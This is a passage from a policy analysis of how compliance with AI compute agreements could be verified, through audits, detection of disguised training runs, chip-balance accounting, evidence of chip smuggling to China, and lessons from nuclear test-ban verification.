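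Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. That figure is a forecast for a system that doesn't exist yet.

An error of 6% would also matter more for checking a compute threshold than for checking a company's overall allocation. If a company had a million H100-equivalents and the auditors could be wrong about 6% of its compute, the error could cover 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 49 days at 40% utilisation. An error of that size could hide an entire training run while hardly changing the published percentages.

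Lifland points out that auditors have to check both that the compute they can see is allocated as reported and that the company has no other compute. To check the allocation, they need access to the logs and code, because a safety experiment and a capabilities experiment can use the same chips in much the same way. An outside monitor can help more with finding unreported compute, by comparing the reported chip-hours with chip purchases and electricity use. If a company reports 50,000 H100s at a site that draws enough power for 71,000, it would need to explain the difference.

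Legal penalties could give the company another reason to report accurately. Dean and Larsen would start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later move the disclosures into financial reports or another channel with real liability for false statements. Executives might then order their own checks before signing, although the liability would do little to deter those who were part of a deception.

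### Honest and dishonest operators

All four experiments tested both ordinary and disguised work, and in each the researchers played the dishonest operator themselves. The table compares the results for ordinary work with those for the most effective disguises.

| Experiment | Ordinary work | Most effective disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | 96–100% of five-minute traces detected | 27% detected |
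| Gargiulo and Kulp, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected |
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine kinds of chip | 97.6% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Size estimates, two V100s | 10.4% median error | About 25% median error, and 41% too low at worst |

An honest operator's work varies for reasons unrelated to the monitor, so a detector's average accuracy on past jobs is a fair guide to its accuracy on the next. A dishonest operator can try many disguises and use the best one, so the detection probability that matters is the lowest, not the average. Rahman and Tajdari's software averaged about 92% accuracy on disguises it had no examples of. But a dishonest operator would choose one of the few that reduced detection to between 43% and 87%, which Rahman and Tajdari designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector.

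A detector that is more accurate on ordinary jobs can be easier to mislead. In the V100 experiment, the neural network gave the best estimates for ordinary jobs but made the largest errors on disguised ones. In another test, the monitoring software counted a single run as four smaller ones, which is a serious mistake if the rule depends on the size of each run.

These results may also be too favourable to the monitor, because they include only the disguises that a few researchers thought of. A government could spend far more time looking for a better one. But a disguise is much less useful once the monitor knows about it. After Gargiulo and Kulp added examples of a disguise to their software's training data, it recognised nearly all later uses, and Rahman and Tajdari got the same result with theirs. Gargiulo and Kulp also raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% with an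 extra rule, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind.

Disguises also slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp's reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute traces, but a monitor that watched for a whole day still detected 87% of the runs. Watching for longer would have helped little, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably never have been detected.

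When Kimpson and colleagues used this disguise to train a real model, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. With that overhead, the 41-day run at the 100 MW site would take about 79 days. However, their model had only 30 million parameters, so the overhead for a leading developer's model could be quite different. Larger runs may also be easier to detect because they use many chips. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, though they tested it on no more than eight.

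### A trial with an opposing team

A trial could measure how much accuracy a monitor loses against a dishonest operator. It would need a working cluster of perhaps 1,000 chips, a referee and two teams that had not worked together. The monitoring team would choose its detector and its alarm cut-off in advance. The opposing team would get a full description of both and several months to prepare, and the trial would limit how much extra compute it could use.

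Each day, the referee would decide at random whether the cluster served users, trained a model openly or trained one in disguise. The monitors would receive only the signals they could expect in practice, and would judge whether training had taken place and estimate its size. The referee would then compare their answers with sealed logs. A disguised run would count only if it produced a model as good as one from an open run, so the trial would also show how many extra resources each disguise required.

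If the monitors caught 49 of 50 open runs and 35 of 50 disguised ones, the gap would be 28 percentage points, give or take about 13. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, those 100 day-long runs would cost about $7 million. Ideally, several opposing teams would take part, and the study would quote the monitors' result against the most successful team.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% a day, the monitors would need about 300 days of ordinary model serving without an alarm, though those days could be spread across several data centres.

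Publicly funded clusters could supply some of this data. One proposal is that they publish their chips' readings with a label for each job, perhaps starting with Alps, a Swiss machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers could use this archive to improve their detectors and measure false alarms on real work. The contributors would be volunteers with little to hide, so researchers would still need the opposing team to measure how well the detectors catch disguised training.

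## Whether chips can be counted closely enough to rule out a hidden cluster

A monitor that can't find a hidden data centre can still ask whether enough chips are missing to fill one. It starts with the chips it knows a country has made or imported, and subtracts those it has located and those the country has retired or exported:

unaccounted for = made + imported − located − retired − exported

If the result is close to zero and every term is right, the country has no large hidden cluster, and the monitor has learned this without searching for buildings. It is hard to decide how close to zero the result must be.

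### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

Even an honest country's balance won't come to exactly zero. On the day of the count, some chips are in lorries and warehouses. A distributor may record a sale twice, or a company may scrap old servers without noting which chips were in them. The standard error of the count is the typical size of these errors combined. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it depends mostly on the largest error. Errors of 50,000, 50,000 and 200,000 chips combine to about 212,000. Halving both of the smaller errors reduces the total only to about 203,000.

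An honest country's balance will exceed 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a cut-off at that level gives a 5% false-alarm rate. To be detected 95% of the time, a real diversion has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the cut-off. In general:

smallest diversion = (z for false alarms + z for detection) × standard error

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to each chosen probability on a bell curve.

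Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and the count has a standard error of 2%, or 200,000 chips. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the smallest diversion a monitor can detect is 3.29 × 200,000, or about 658,000 chips. If the monitor accepts a 50% chance of detection, the multiplier falls to 1.645 and the smallest diversion is about 329,000 chips. Both would be very large clusters. At 40% utilisation, 658,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five days, while 100,000 would take about 30 days. Detecting a diversion of 100,000 chips with the original 95% probability and 5% false-alarm rate would require a standard error of about 0.3%.

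The 2% is only an illustration, and timing alone could cause a larger error. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were operating if chips take three months to enter service. The difference of 4 million over three months is about 300,000 a week. If the delay were one week longer than the monitor assumed, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would appear to be missing.

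A balance for a single company can be more informative. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. A 2% error would be fewer than 3,000 chips, so ordinary miscounting can't explain a gap of 50,000. But the gap doesn't show where the chips went. Some may have been in storage, and Epoch's model allows that none may have reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

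### Errors with a motive

The formula assumes that the errors are unbiased, meaning they don't consistently make the balance too high or too low. A government with chips to hide would want to make it too low. Suppose it diverts 658,000 chips and falsely reports 300,000 of them as scrapped. The balance will show about 358,000 missing, just above the cut-off of 329,000, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 56%. If the government falsely reports all 658,000 as scrapped, the chance is 5%, the same as for an honest country. Counting again doesn't help, because the false entry will still be there.

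The monitor could refuse to subtract any chip it hasn't seen destroyed. The balance would then give an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, but honest companies that threw away old servers years ago would look suspicious.

Smuggling causes a different problem, because smuggled chips never appear in the import figures. A country could hide several hundred thousand of them and its national balance would still show no gap. Hiding them from a worldwide balance would be harder, because the chips left a factory and some other country's records should show that they arrived there and then disappeared.

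### An estimate of chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The smuggling that followed is probably the best test of how well outsiders can count chips that their owners want to hide. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

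Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain, of which indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Almost 90% of these come from two cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and an alleged scheme by employees of the American server maker Supermicro to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, and suggest that the true amount was larger.

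Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its median assumption is that about 25% of diverted computing power has been detected. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this share, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Epoch bases the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). This is reasonable when there is nothing better, but it means that the most important number in the calculation relies partly on data about other crimes. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

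Epoch's other method starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, assuming between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. It then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS (2025), an American think tank whose work Epoch drew on, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. Server listings that mentioned stock offered about 1,200 chips on average, although several dealers could be advertising the same chips.

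The two routes roughly agree, but their ranges are so wide that they were very likely to overlap. Epoch averages them, which produces a narrower range than either one. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two routes go wrong for different reasons, and Epoch says some of the same chips probably appear in both. Other estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch also adapted its market model from CNAS.

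At present, a balance of China's chips could detect only a very large diversion. If smuggled imports are known only to within Epoch's 90% range, the smallest diversion it could detect with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two-thirds of China's whole stock. This equals the width of Epoch's range, because a 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard errors wide, and a diversion must be that large to be detected at those rates. The figure is rough because Epoch's distribution is lopsided, and it leaves out every other error in the count.

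Chip smuggling also tends to be discovered late. Epoch assumes a higher detection rate for it than for some other illegal trades, partly because catching a repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. Finding those shipments helps with a historical count, but a training run on the chips may already have finished.

### Loan filings, customs records and released models

Some smuggled chips appear in Chinese government records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the Washington research group C4ADS, used these records to find that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also used trade data to find another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

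At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain roughly 440 chips. Those chips and the university purchases together come to less than a thousandth of Epoch's median estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. The findings are strong evidence that restricted chips reach China, but they can't show how many.

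Bloomberg News reported finding more powerful hardware in November 2026, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese company had borrowed 96 million yuan against a rack of servers in a Shanghai data centre, and the bank's filings listed the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72 assembled by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. The rack holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. Nobody may ship Blackwell chips to China without an American licence. Nvidia's chief executive had said such racks were too big to smuggle, since they can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes.

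A customs record from May 2025 described an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai as "storage chassis" but listed the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost about $264,000, which is far too much for a storage chassis but plausible for a server with H100-generation chips. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 units.

These discoveries depended on loan filings, which weren't written to track chips. Lenders have good reason to record serial numbers, so they know exactly what they can seize if a borrower doesn't pay. But these filings cover only equipment that companies have borrowed against. Local media described the Shanghai site as designed for up to 800,000 servers, and according to The Straits Times, the smuggled hardware in the filings is a small fraction of what the site would need. A government could build a secret cluster without a bank loan,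 and smugglers who have seen the news coverage may now leave out serial numbers.

Evidence can also come from the AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. If the method is reliable, a monitor could use it to identify which type of chip a developer used, which satellite images can't show.

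A trace in a model would not show where the chips were. Chinese companies can generally rent Nvidia chips in other countries without breaking American rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials also feared some had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. A trace is therefore weak evidence that anybody smuggled chips into China. It is also available only if the developer releases the model, which the owner of a hidden cluster would have little reason to do.

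### Plan A's hidden stock

Kokotajlo's team expects a much more complete count, which would locate all but 1.5% of existing chips. The supplement to Plan A on covert projects estimates the share of the world's AI compute that China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming that the United States enforces Plan A's policies competently and that China starts a well-run effort to divert chips one year before the agreement.

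The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so this range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader who discussed the supplement with its authors reported its median as 1.5 million, about 0.75% of the world's stock.

The 1.5% and the 1.5 million therefore seem to measure different things. Astral Codex Ten applies the 1.5% to China's own chips. If China held a tenth of the world's stock, 1.5% of its chips would be 300,000, and a hidden 1.5 million would be 7.5% of its chips. The 1.5% fits the supplement better as a share of the world's compute, which puts it just above the top of the supplement's range.

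In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo also argued that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. This suggests that a count could work, but the figure describes where chips are before an agreement gives anyone a reason to move them. In Plan A's world, the other 1% would be 2 million H100-equivalents.

The median of 1.5 million does not include the chance of finding the project after the agreement starts. In the scenario, improved technology such as lie detectors leaves little doubt by 2040 that there is no covert project. The team is less sure about detection without that technology, but still thinks a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size in one branch of the scenario, would very likely be discovered. AI research done in the open would use about 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as that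 project. The team thinks progress depends heavily on compute, so it expects the covert project to fall far behind.

Several members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they say that substantial uncertainty remains. The research they would most like to see includes better modelling of such projects and of ways to deter and detect them.

The record of export controls is a reason to be more pessimistic. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is equal to about 3% of the world's computing stock at the end of 2025. Even the bottom of its range (290,000) is about 1.4%, which is the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch counted about two years of smuggling, much of which authorities or journalists have since uncovered, while Plan A counts only what China could acquire in about a year without clear evidence coming to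 light. Still, Plan A's range depends on enforcement working much better than American export controls have so far.

A chip balance could check the estimate only if it were very precise. The count would need a standard error of about 0.23% to detect 1.5 million missing chips out of 200 million with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. With the 2% error in the earlier illustration, the smallest diversion it could detect at those rates would be about 13 million chips.

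### Asking a chip where it is

Unlike plutonium in solution, chips are separate objects with serial numbers. A monitor with a complete register can therefore pick a particular chip and ask its owner to prove where it is, rather than only comparing totals.

One way to check a chip's location remotely is to time its replies to a server whose location is known. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond between query and reply allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the chip will usually be much closer than the limit. The owner can delay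 a reply but can't speed it up, so they can't make a distant chip appear nearby unless someone has extracted its secret key.

This is precise enough to show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not which building it is in. Near a border it may not even identify the country, since a one-millisecond reply to a server in Hong Kong could come from Shenzhen, on the mainland. A check from outside is also too imprecise to distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one across town.

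If the monitor has a register of 10 million chips, it can check a random sample of them, as nuclear inspectors do with containers. The table shows how many chips it would have to check for a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. For comparison, it also shows how accurate a balance would have to be for 95% detection with 5% false alarms.

| Chips missing from a register of 10 million | Standard error a balance would need | Chips to check at random |
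|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 658,000 | 2% | about 46 |

Three thousand checks could therefore reveal a loss far too small to show up in any realistic balance. But some honest owners' chips will also fail to answer, because they are broken, switched off or on a network with no outside connection. If 1% of chips are silent for these reasons, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, along with about three from a diversion of 10,000 chips. The monitor would have to follow up all 33, and some may require an inspector's visit to account for them convincingly.

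Random checks also can't find chips that aren't on the register, such as those from an undeclared factory or older ones whose records have gone missing. But they would cover most smuggled Nvidia chips if the register listed every chip Nvidia had made, whichever country it was supposed to be in.

The legal basis for compulsory checks was still unsettled in 2026. That year a US congressional committee was urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips. Without such a law or an international agreement, a monitor has to rely on owners who agree to be checked. An American export law would not cover the chips that Huawei makes in China.

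### Data that would narrow the count

The most useful data would probably be the records of the companies that assemble servers. Bloomberg traced the Shanghai rack to Gigabyte, but Gigabyte refused to say who had bought it or when, citing company policy. If a monitor could match every serial number to its first buyer, it would know which customer to question about each missing chip. For chips made in China, it would also need production figures from the factories, which an outsider would otherwise have to estimate.

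A record of when each chip entered service would also remove the timing error, which at the end of 2025 was about 300,000 H100-equivalents for every week of delay. Recording the serial numbers of destroyed chips, with proof of destruction, would make it harder to report diverted chips as scrap.

A monitor also needs chip counts that don't depend on other outside signals. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch estimates OpenAI's holdings by converting the megawatts of capacity OpenAI added each year into chips, using Nvidia's sales mix for that year. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but comparing the estimate with the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres would not be an independent check, because the estimate is itself based on power capacity.

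Finally, investigators could use serial numbers to measure how much smuggling comes to light, instead of assuming it as Epoch does. They could record the numbers of smuggled chips on sale in China and see how many belonged to cases the authorities already knew about. If 50 out of 200 did, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a range of 19% to 31%. The estimated total is inversely proportional to this rate, so it would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, compared with a factor of eight for Epoch's range of 10% to 80%. But the sample would include only chips that dealers were willing to show to strangers. A government filling a secret data centre might buy its chips through other channels, where smuggling might be detected less often.

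## How much assurance each governance aim requires

A chip count that could miss 100,000 chips might be good enough for some AI agreements but not others, depending on what a violator could do with those chips and how quickly the other side could respond. Nuclear negotiators argued for decades about how much assurance was enough, and in one of their best-known disputes the two sides were four inspections a year apart.

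### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to some doubtful sites. Time's *World test ban chronology* reports that Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20, and that Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Moscow was offering two or three.

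Part of the gap may have come from a misunderstanding. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, but the Soviets reported an offer of two to four. Khrushchev accepted that offer in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962.

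Daley argues in War on the Rocks that neither number came from a technical expert and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. That is mostly right, but seismology did influence the American figure. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Secretary of State Dean Rusk explains that scientists had more than halved an earlier estimate of Soviet earthquakes of a given size, which allowed Washington to reduce its demand to seven. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), a Romanian delegate criticises the Americans over the same correction, complaining that they had spent four years defending a number based on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936.

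Testimony at the Senate hearing lets us estimate the value of the four extra inspections. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the US disarmament agency, said his staff had examined about 170 seismic events from an average year in the Soviet Union. After they removed those that were too deep or under the sea, 30 to 40 remained. Suppose there were 35, including any secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random.

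| Secret tests among the 35 events | Chance of inspecting at least one, with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% |
| 5 | 38% | 70% |

Inspectors would have done better than this calculation suggests if they chose the most suspicious events, and worse if they searched the wrong place. The American proposal let them search up to 500 square kilometres for each event, and the host could exclude a sensitive defence installation. Rusk told the senators that even a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the arrangements were bad. Still, the calculation shows that the two governments were arguing over roughly a doubling of the chance of catching a violation, from three inspections to seven. Neither number came close to certainty, and a government couldn't use seismology to decide whether a 20% chance was enough.

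Rusk answered that the assurance needed depended on what a missed test would do. He set three requirements for an effective treaty: verification had to deter the Soviet Union from cheating, any undetected cheating had to be too limited to affect the military balance substantially, and the United States had to be ready to resume testing if the Soviet Union openly abandoned the treaty. The President's advisers had concluded that secret tests small enough to escape detection would not alter the balance, so Rusk could accept a fairly low chance of catching any one of them.

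The talks on a complete ban failed anyway. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, which avoided the verification problem because only a ban on those tests needed inspectors.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

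In the 1970s, American officials called verification "adequate" if it could reveal cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time for the United States to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". At hearings on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

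The two definitions are nearly the same. Both depend on the size of the violation and the time available, and neither gives a probability. In practice, officials differed in how they treated doubtful evidence and small breaches. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the Reagan administration wanted much less ambiguity before it would call verification effective. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker said that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

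A violation is "militarily significant" if it would change what one side could do to the other. The missile treaty shows how much cheating this standard allows. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty while American inspectors watched. But in 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a type of shorter-range missile the treaty covered. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of them to three allies without declaring them, and the inspections had missed them. That was about 4% of the number destroyed. The US government called this a probable violation but still concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

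People who agree on the facts of a violation can disagree about how much it matters. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that officials had wrongly dismissed Soviet violations as unimportant, citing a new intercontinental missile and missile-tracking radars. Hafemeister accepts that the radar at Krasnoyarsk was a clear violation, but says it would have done little to help the Soviet Union shoot down American missiles. The foreword to Krass's book warns that such disputes often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

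The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds the test of whether remedies could reverse the damage in time. This test is especially hard for AI to pass because a state can destroy an illegal missile but can't be sure of destroying every copy of an illegal AI model.

### Putting numbers on the definition

The size of an AI violation can be expressed as a lead. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer who uses k times as much compute as everyone else gets a model that the others could not match for

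lead in years = ln(k) / ln(3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Twice the compute gives a lead of about seven and a half months, three times gives a year, and ten times gives just over two years. This is a rough guide, since it assumes that everyone has the same algorithms and that ability depends only on compute and algorithms.

The detection probability can then be derived from the risk a government will accept. Let v be the chance that the other side attempts a violation, and r the greatest chance of an undetected violation that the government is willing to live with. The detection probability p must satisfy

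p ≥ 1 − r/v

If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will try to cheat, it needs a detection probability of 70% to keep the risk of undetected cheating at 6%. It needs 90% for a risk of 2%, and 99% for 0.2%. Good monitoring should also make an attempt less likely if it meets the condition for deterrence, so these figures are conservative.

Each aim also requires a limit on false alarms. If a regulator watches 50 companies and can follow up five false alarms a year, it can accept a rate of 10% per company per year. A government that would treat an alarm as a treaty breach can accept far fewer false alarms.

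The detection and false-alarm rates determine how accurate the monitor has to be. As with the chip balance, the violation must be at least 1.28 times the standard error of the measurement for 50% detection with 10% false alarms, and at least 4.65 times for 99% detection with 1% false alarms.

### Domestic reporting duties

If a company fails to report a large training run, the regulator doesn't get a safety report, but it can still demand one later. The company remains subject to the courts, and releasing the model may prompt questions. Failing to detect the run therefore does fairly little harm, unless the model causes an accident that the report would have helped to prevent.

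There is little point in pursuing a run just above the threshold, because the European Commission allows developers an error of 30% and developers can reasonably disagree about which computation to count. A run at twice the threshold is much harder to explain as an honest mistake, so that is a sensible minimum size for a violation worth pursuing.

Detection can be slow, because a regulator that discovers an unreported run within a year can still fine the company and obtain the report. A false alarm leads to a letter and perhaps takes up a few days of the company's time. A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a company if the penalty exceeds what it saves by not reporting.

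With a 50% detection probability and a 10% false-alarm rate, the regulator can tolerate a large measurement error. A company at twice the threshold uses about twice as much compute as one just below it. If that gap has to equal 1.28 standard errors, the regulator's estimate of a run's compute can typically be off by a factor of about 1.7.

### Early warning between rivals

Two rivals might agree to declare large training runs without limiting them, which Daley calls a weaker bargain than a cap. Because both sides keep developing AI, an undeclared run matters only if it is large enough to surprise the other side. Suppose one country's largest declared run is 10^27 FLOP. Its rival could gain a lead of about a year with a secret run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take a million H100s about 90 days and need about 1.4 gigawatts. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would also break the agreement, but it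 would be only a tenth the size of the other country's largest declared run.

If the rival needs another 90 days to test and deploy the model, the whole project takes about six months. A country that needs 90 days to speed up its own programme must learn of the run within 90 days of its start. It might get some earlier warning, because a site of that size takes well over a year to build.

A miss would be unpleasant but probably not disastrous, since the surprised country would still have its own chips and researchers and might be able to catch up. A false alarm might make it speed up its programme needlessly, though it could first ask its rival for an explanation. A government might accept one false alarm every ten years and a 6% risk of being surprised. If the chance of an attempt is 20%, keeping the risk to 6% requires a 70% chance of detecting an attempt.

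In a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, a chip count could have a standard error of about 5.5% and still meet this standard for detecting 1 million hidden H100-equivalents. But a government would probably find it easier to break a declaration rule by using declared chips for an undeclared run than by hiding chips. A count would not detect that, so the monitor would also need evidence of what was running at the known sites.

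### Pacing AI research

A third aim is to slow AI development by limiting how much compute companies spend on AI research. Lifland gives the example of a fixed 10% cap. He argues that governments should slow algorithmic research as well as large training runs, because delaying only the runs would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. Progress might jump when the runs resumed, or a rival might steal the improvements in the meantime.

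A violation of this rule could therefore be hundreds of small experiments, none of which would break a compute threshold, rather than one enormous run. Lifland also distinguishes unconditional caps, which always apply, from conditional caps, which apply only when, for example, a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. A conditional cap needs the same monitoring, which has to be working before the condition is met.

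Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and the cap allows it to use 100,000 of them for research, but it secretly uses another 20,000. Even if research sped up in proportion to compute, which probably overstates the gain, the company would do 12 months of work in ten. If auditors caught it within six months, it would have gained little more than a month.

The misused 20,000 are only 2% of the company's compute, so a low cap makes the auditors' task harder. Dean and Larsen hoped that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% of compute. If a company could exploit all of that error, it could do 60% more research than a 10% cap allows, but only 12% more than a 50% cap allows.

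This aim has the advantage of giving auditors many chances to catch the company. With a report every two weeks, they would see about 13 in six months, so they need only about a 12% chance of detection per report to have an 80% chance over the whole period. Assume again that each report includes a random sample of 30 projects from the compute that the company says is not for AI research. If the extra 2% is in that category, auditors who recognise only one in five of the disguised projects they see would have about an 82% chance of catching the company within six months. As with repeated searches for a hidden site, the real chance is lower if the same disguise keeps working.

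The harm from a missed violation depends on the company's competitors. A month gained by cheating may not matter much in itself, but companies that suspect each other of cheating have less reason to keep complying. A false public accusation could do the same damage. This suggests aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5% per company per year and a standard error of about 0.8% of the company's compute.

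### A cap on the size of training runs

If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, a violator would gain an advantage that everyone else has given up. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and permitted runs are close to it, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP gives the violator a lead of about a year.

A violator could keep a finished model, so meeting Nitze's requirement to deny the other side the benefit means stopping the run before it finishes. The time available for detection is therefore the length of the run minus the time needed to respond, assumed to be 30 days in the table.

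| H100s in the hidden cluster | Days to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Days left in which to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 450 | 420 |
| 50,000 | 180 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 60 |
| 300,000 | 30 | 0 |

The monitor has to find a site with 300,000 chips before the run starts, but has more than a year to find one with 20,000. Shavit's deadline of 30 days after a run ends would be too late to stop the model from being finished, although it could still support a penalty.

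A missed violation would put the other parties at a disadvantage, since they accepted the cap only because they expected everyone to comply. A false alarm could also do harm, because a government that wrongly concludes that its rival has broken the cap may break it in response. A government might therefore want a 90% chance of detecting a cluster of 100,000 chips within 60 days, and a false-alarm rate of 2% a year, or one in 50 years. To meet that standard in a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, a chip count would need a standard error of about 0.3%.

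### A near-total ban

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some existing models already exceed, so the violation that matters is a project that goes well beyond today's models. Nobody knows how far beyond them it would have to go to become dangerous.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. If that were the dangerous level and a response took 30 days, the monitor would have about nine months to detect the project. If the true level were only a third of that, the project would reach it in 100 days, leaving 70 days for detection. If diplomats needed 90 days instead of 30 to agree on a response, only ten days would be left. A monitor that doesn't know how much compute is dangerous has to plan for the shorter detection times.

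MIRI believes that premature superintelligence could cause human extinction, and says that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. Anyone who agrees will want the risk of an undetected project to be very small. If there is a 20% chance that someone attempts one, reducing that risk to 0.2% requires a 99% chance of detecting it. A government that thought the danger was much smaller could accept a lower chance of detection, but it would have less reason to sign the ban.

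False alarms would also be dangerous. Under MIRI's plan, the parties would first respond to a country secretly trying to build superintelligence with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. If those means might include force, even a 1% false-alarm rate per country per year looks high, because a coalition monitoring ten countries would expect a false alarm about once a decade.

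The ban also has to address research. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years, and in just under six years it would fit within the draft's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters. Progress can also be sudden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery would reduce the 10,000 chips to about 1,400, possibly without warning.

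MIRI therefore proposes to prohibit the research itself. It thinks this ban can be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and it suggests using interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The ban would add a second kind of violation to detect, and chip counts and satellite images provide almost no evidence of it.

### The standards compared

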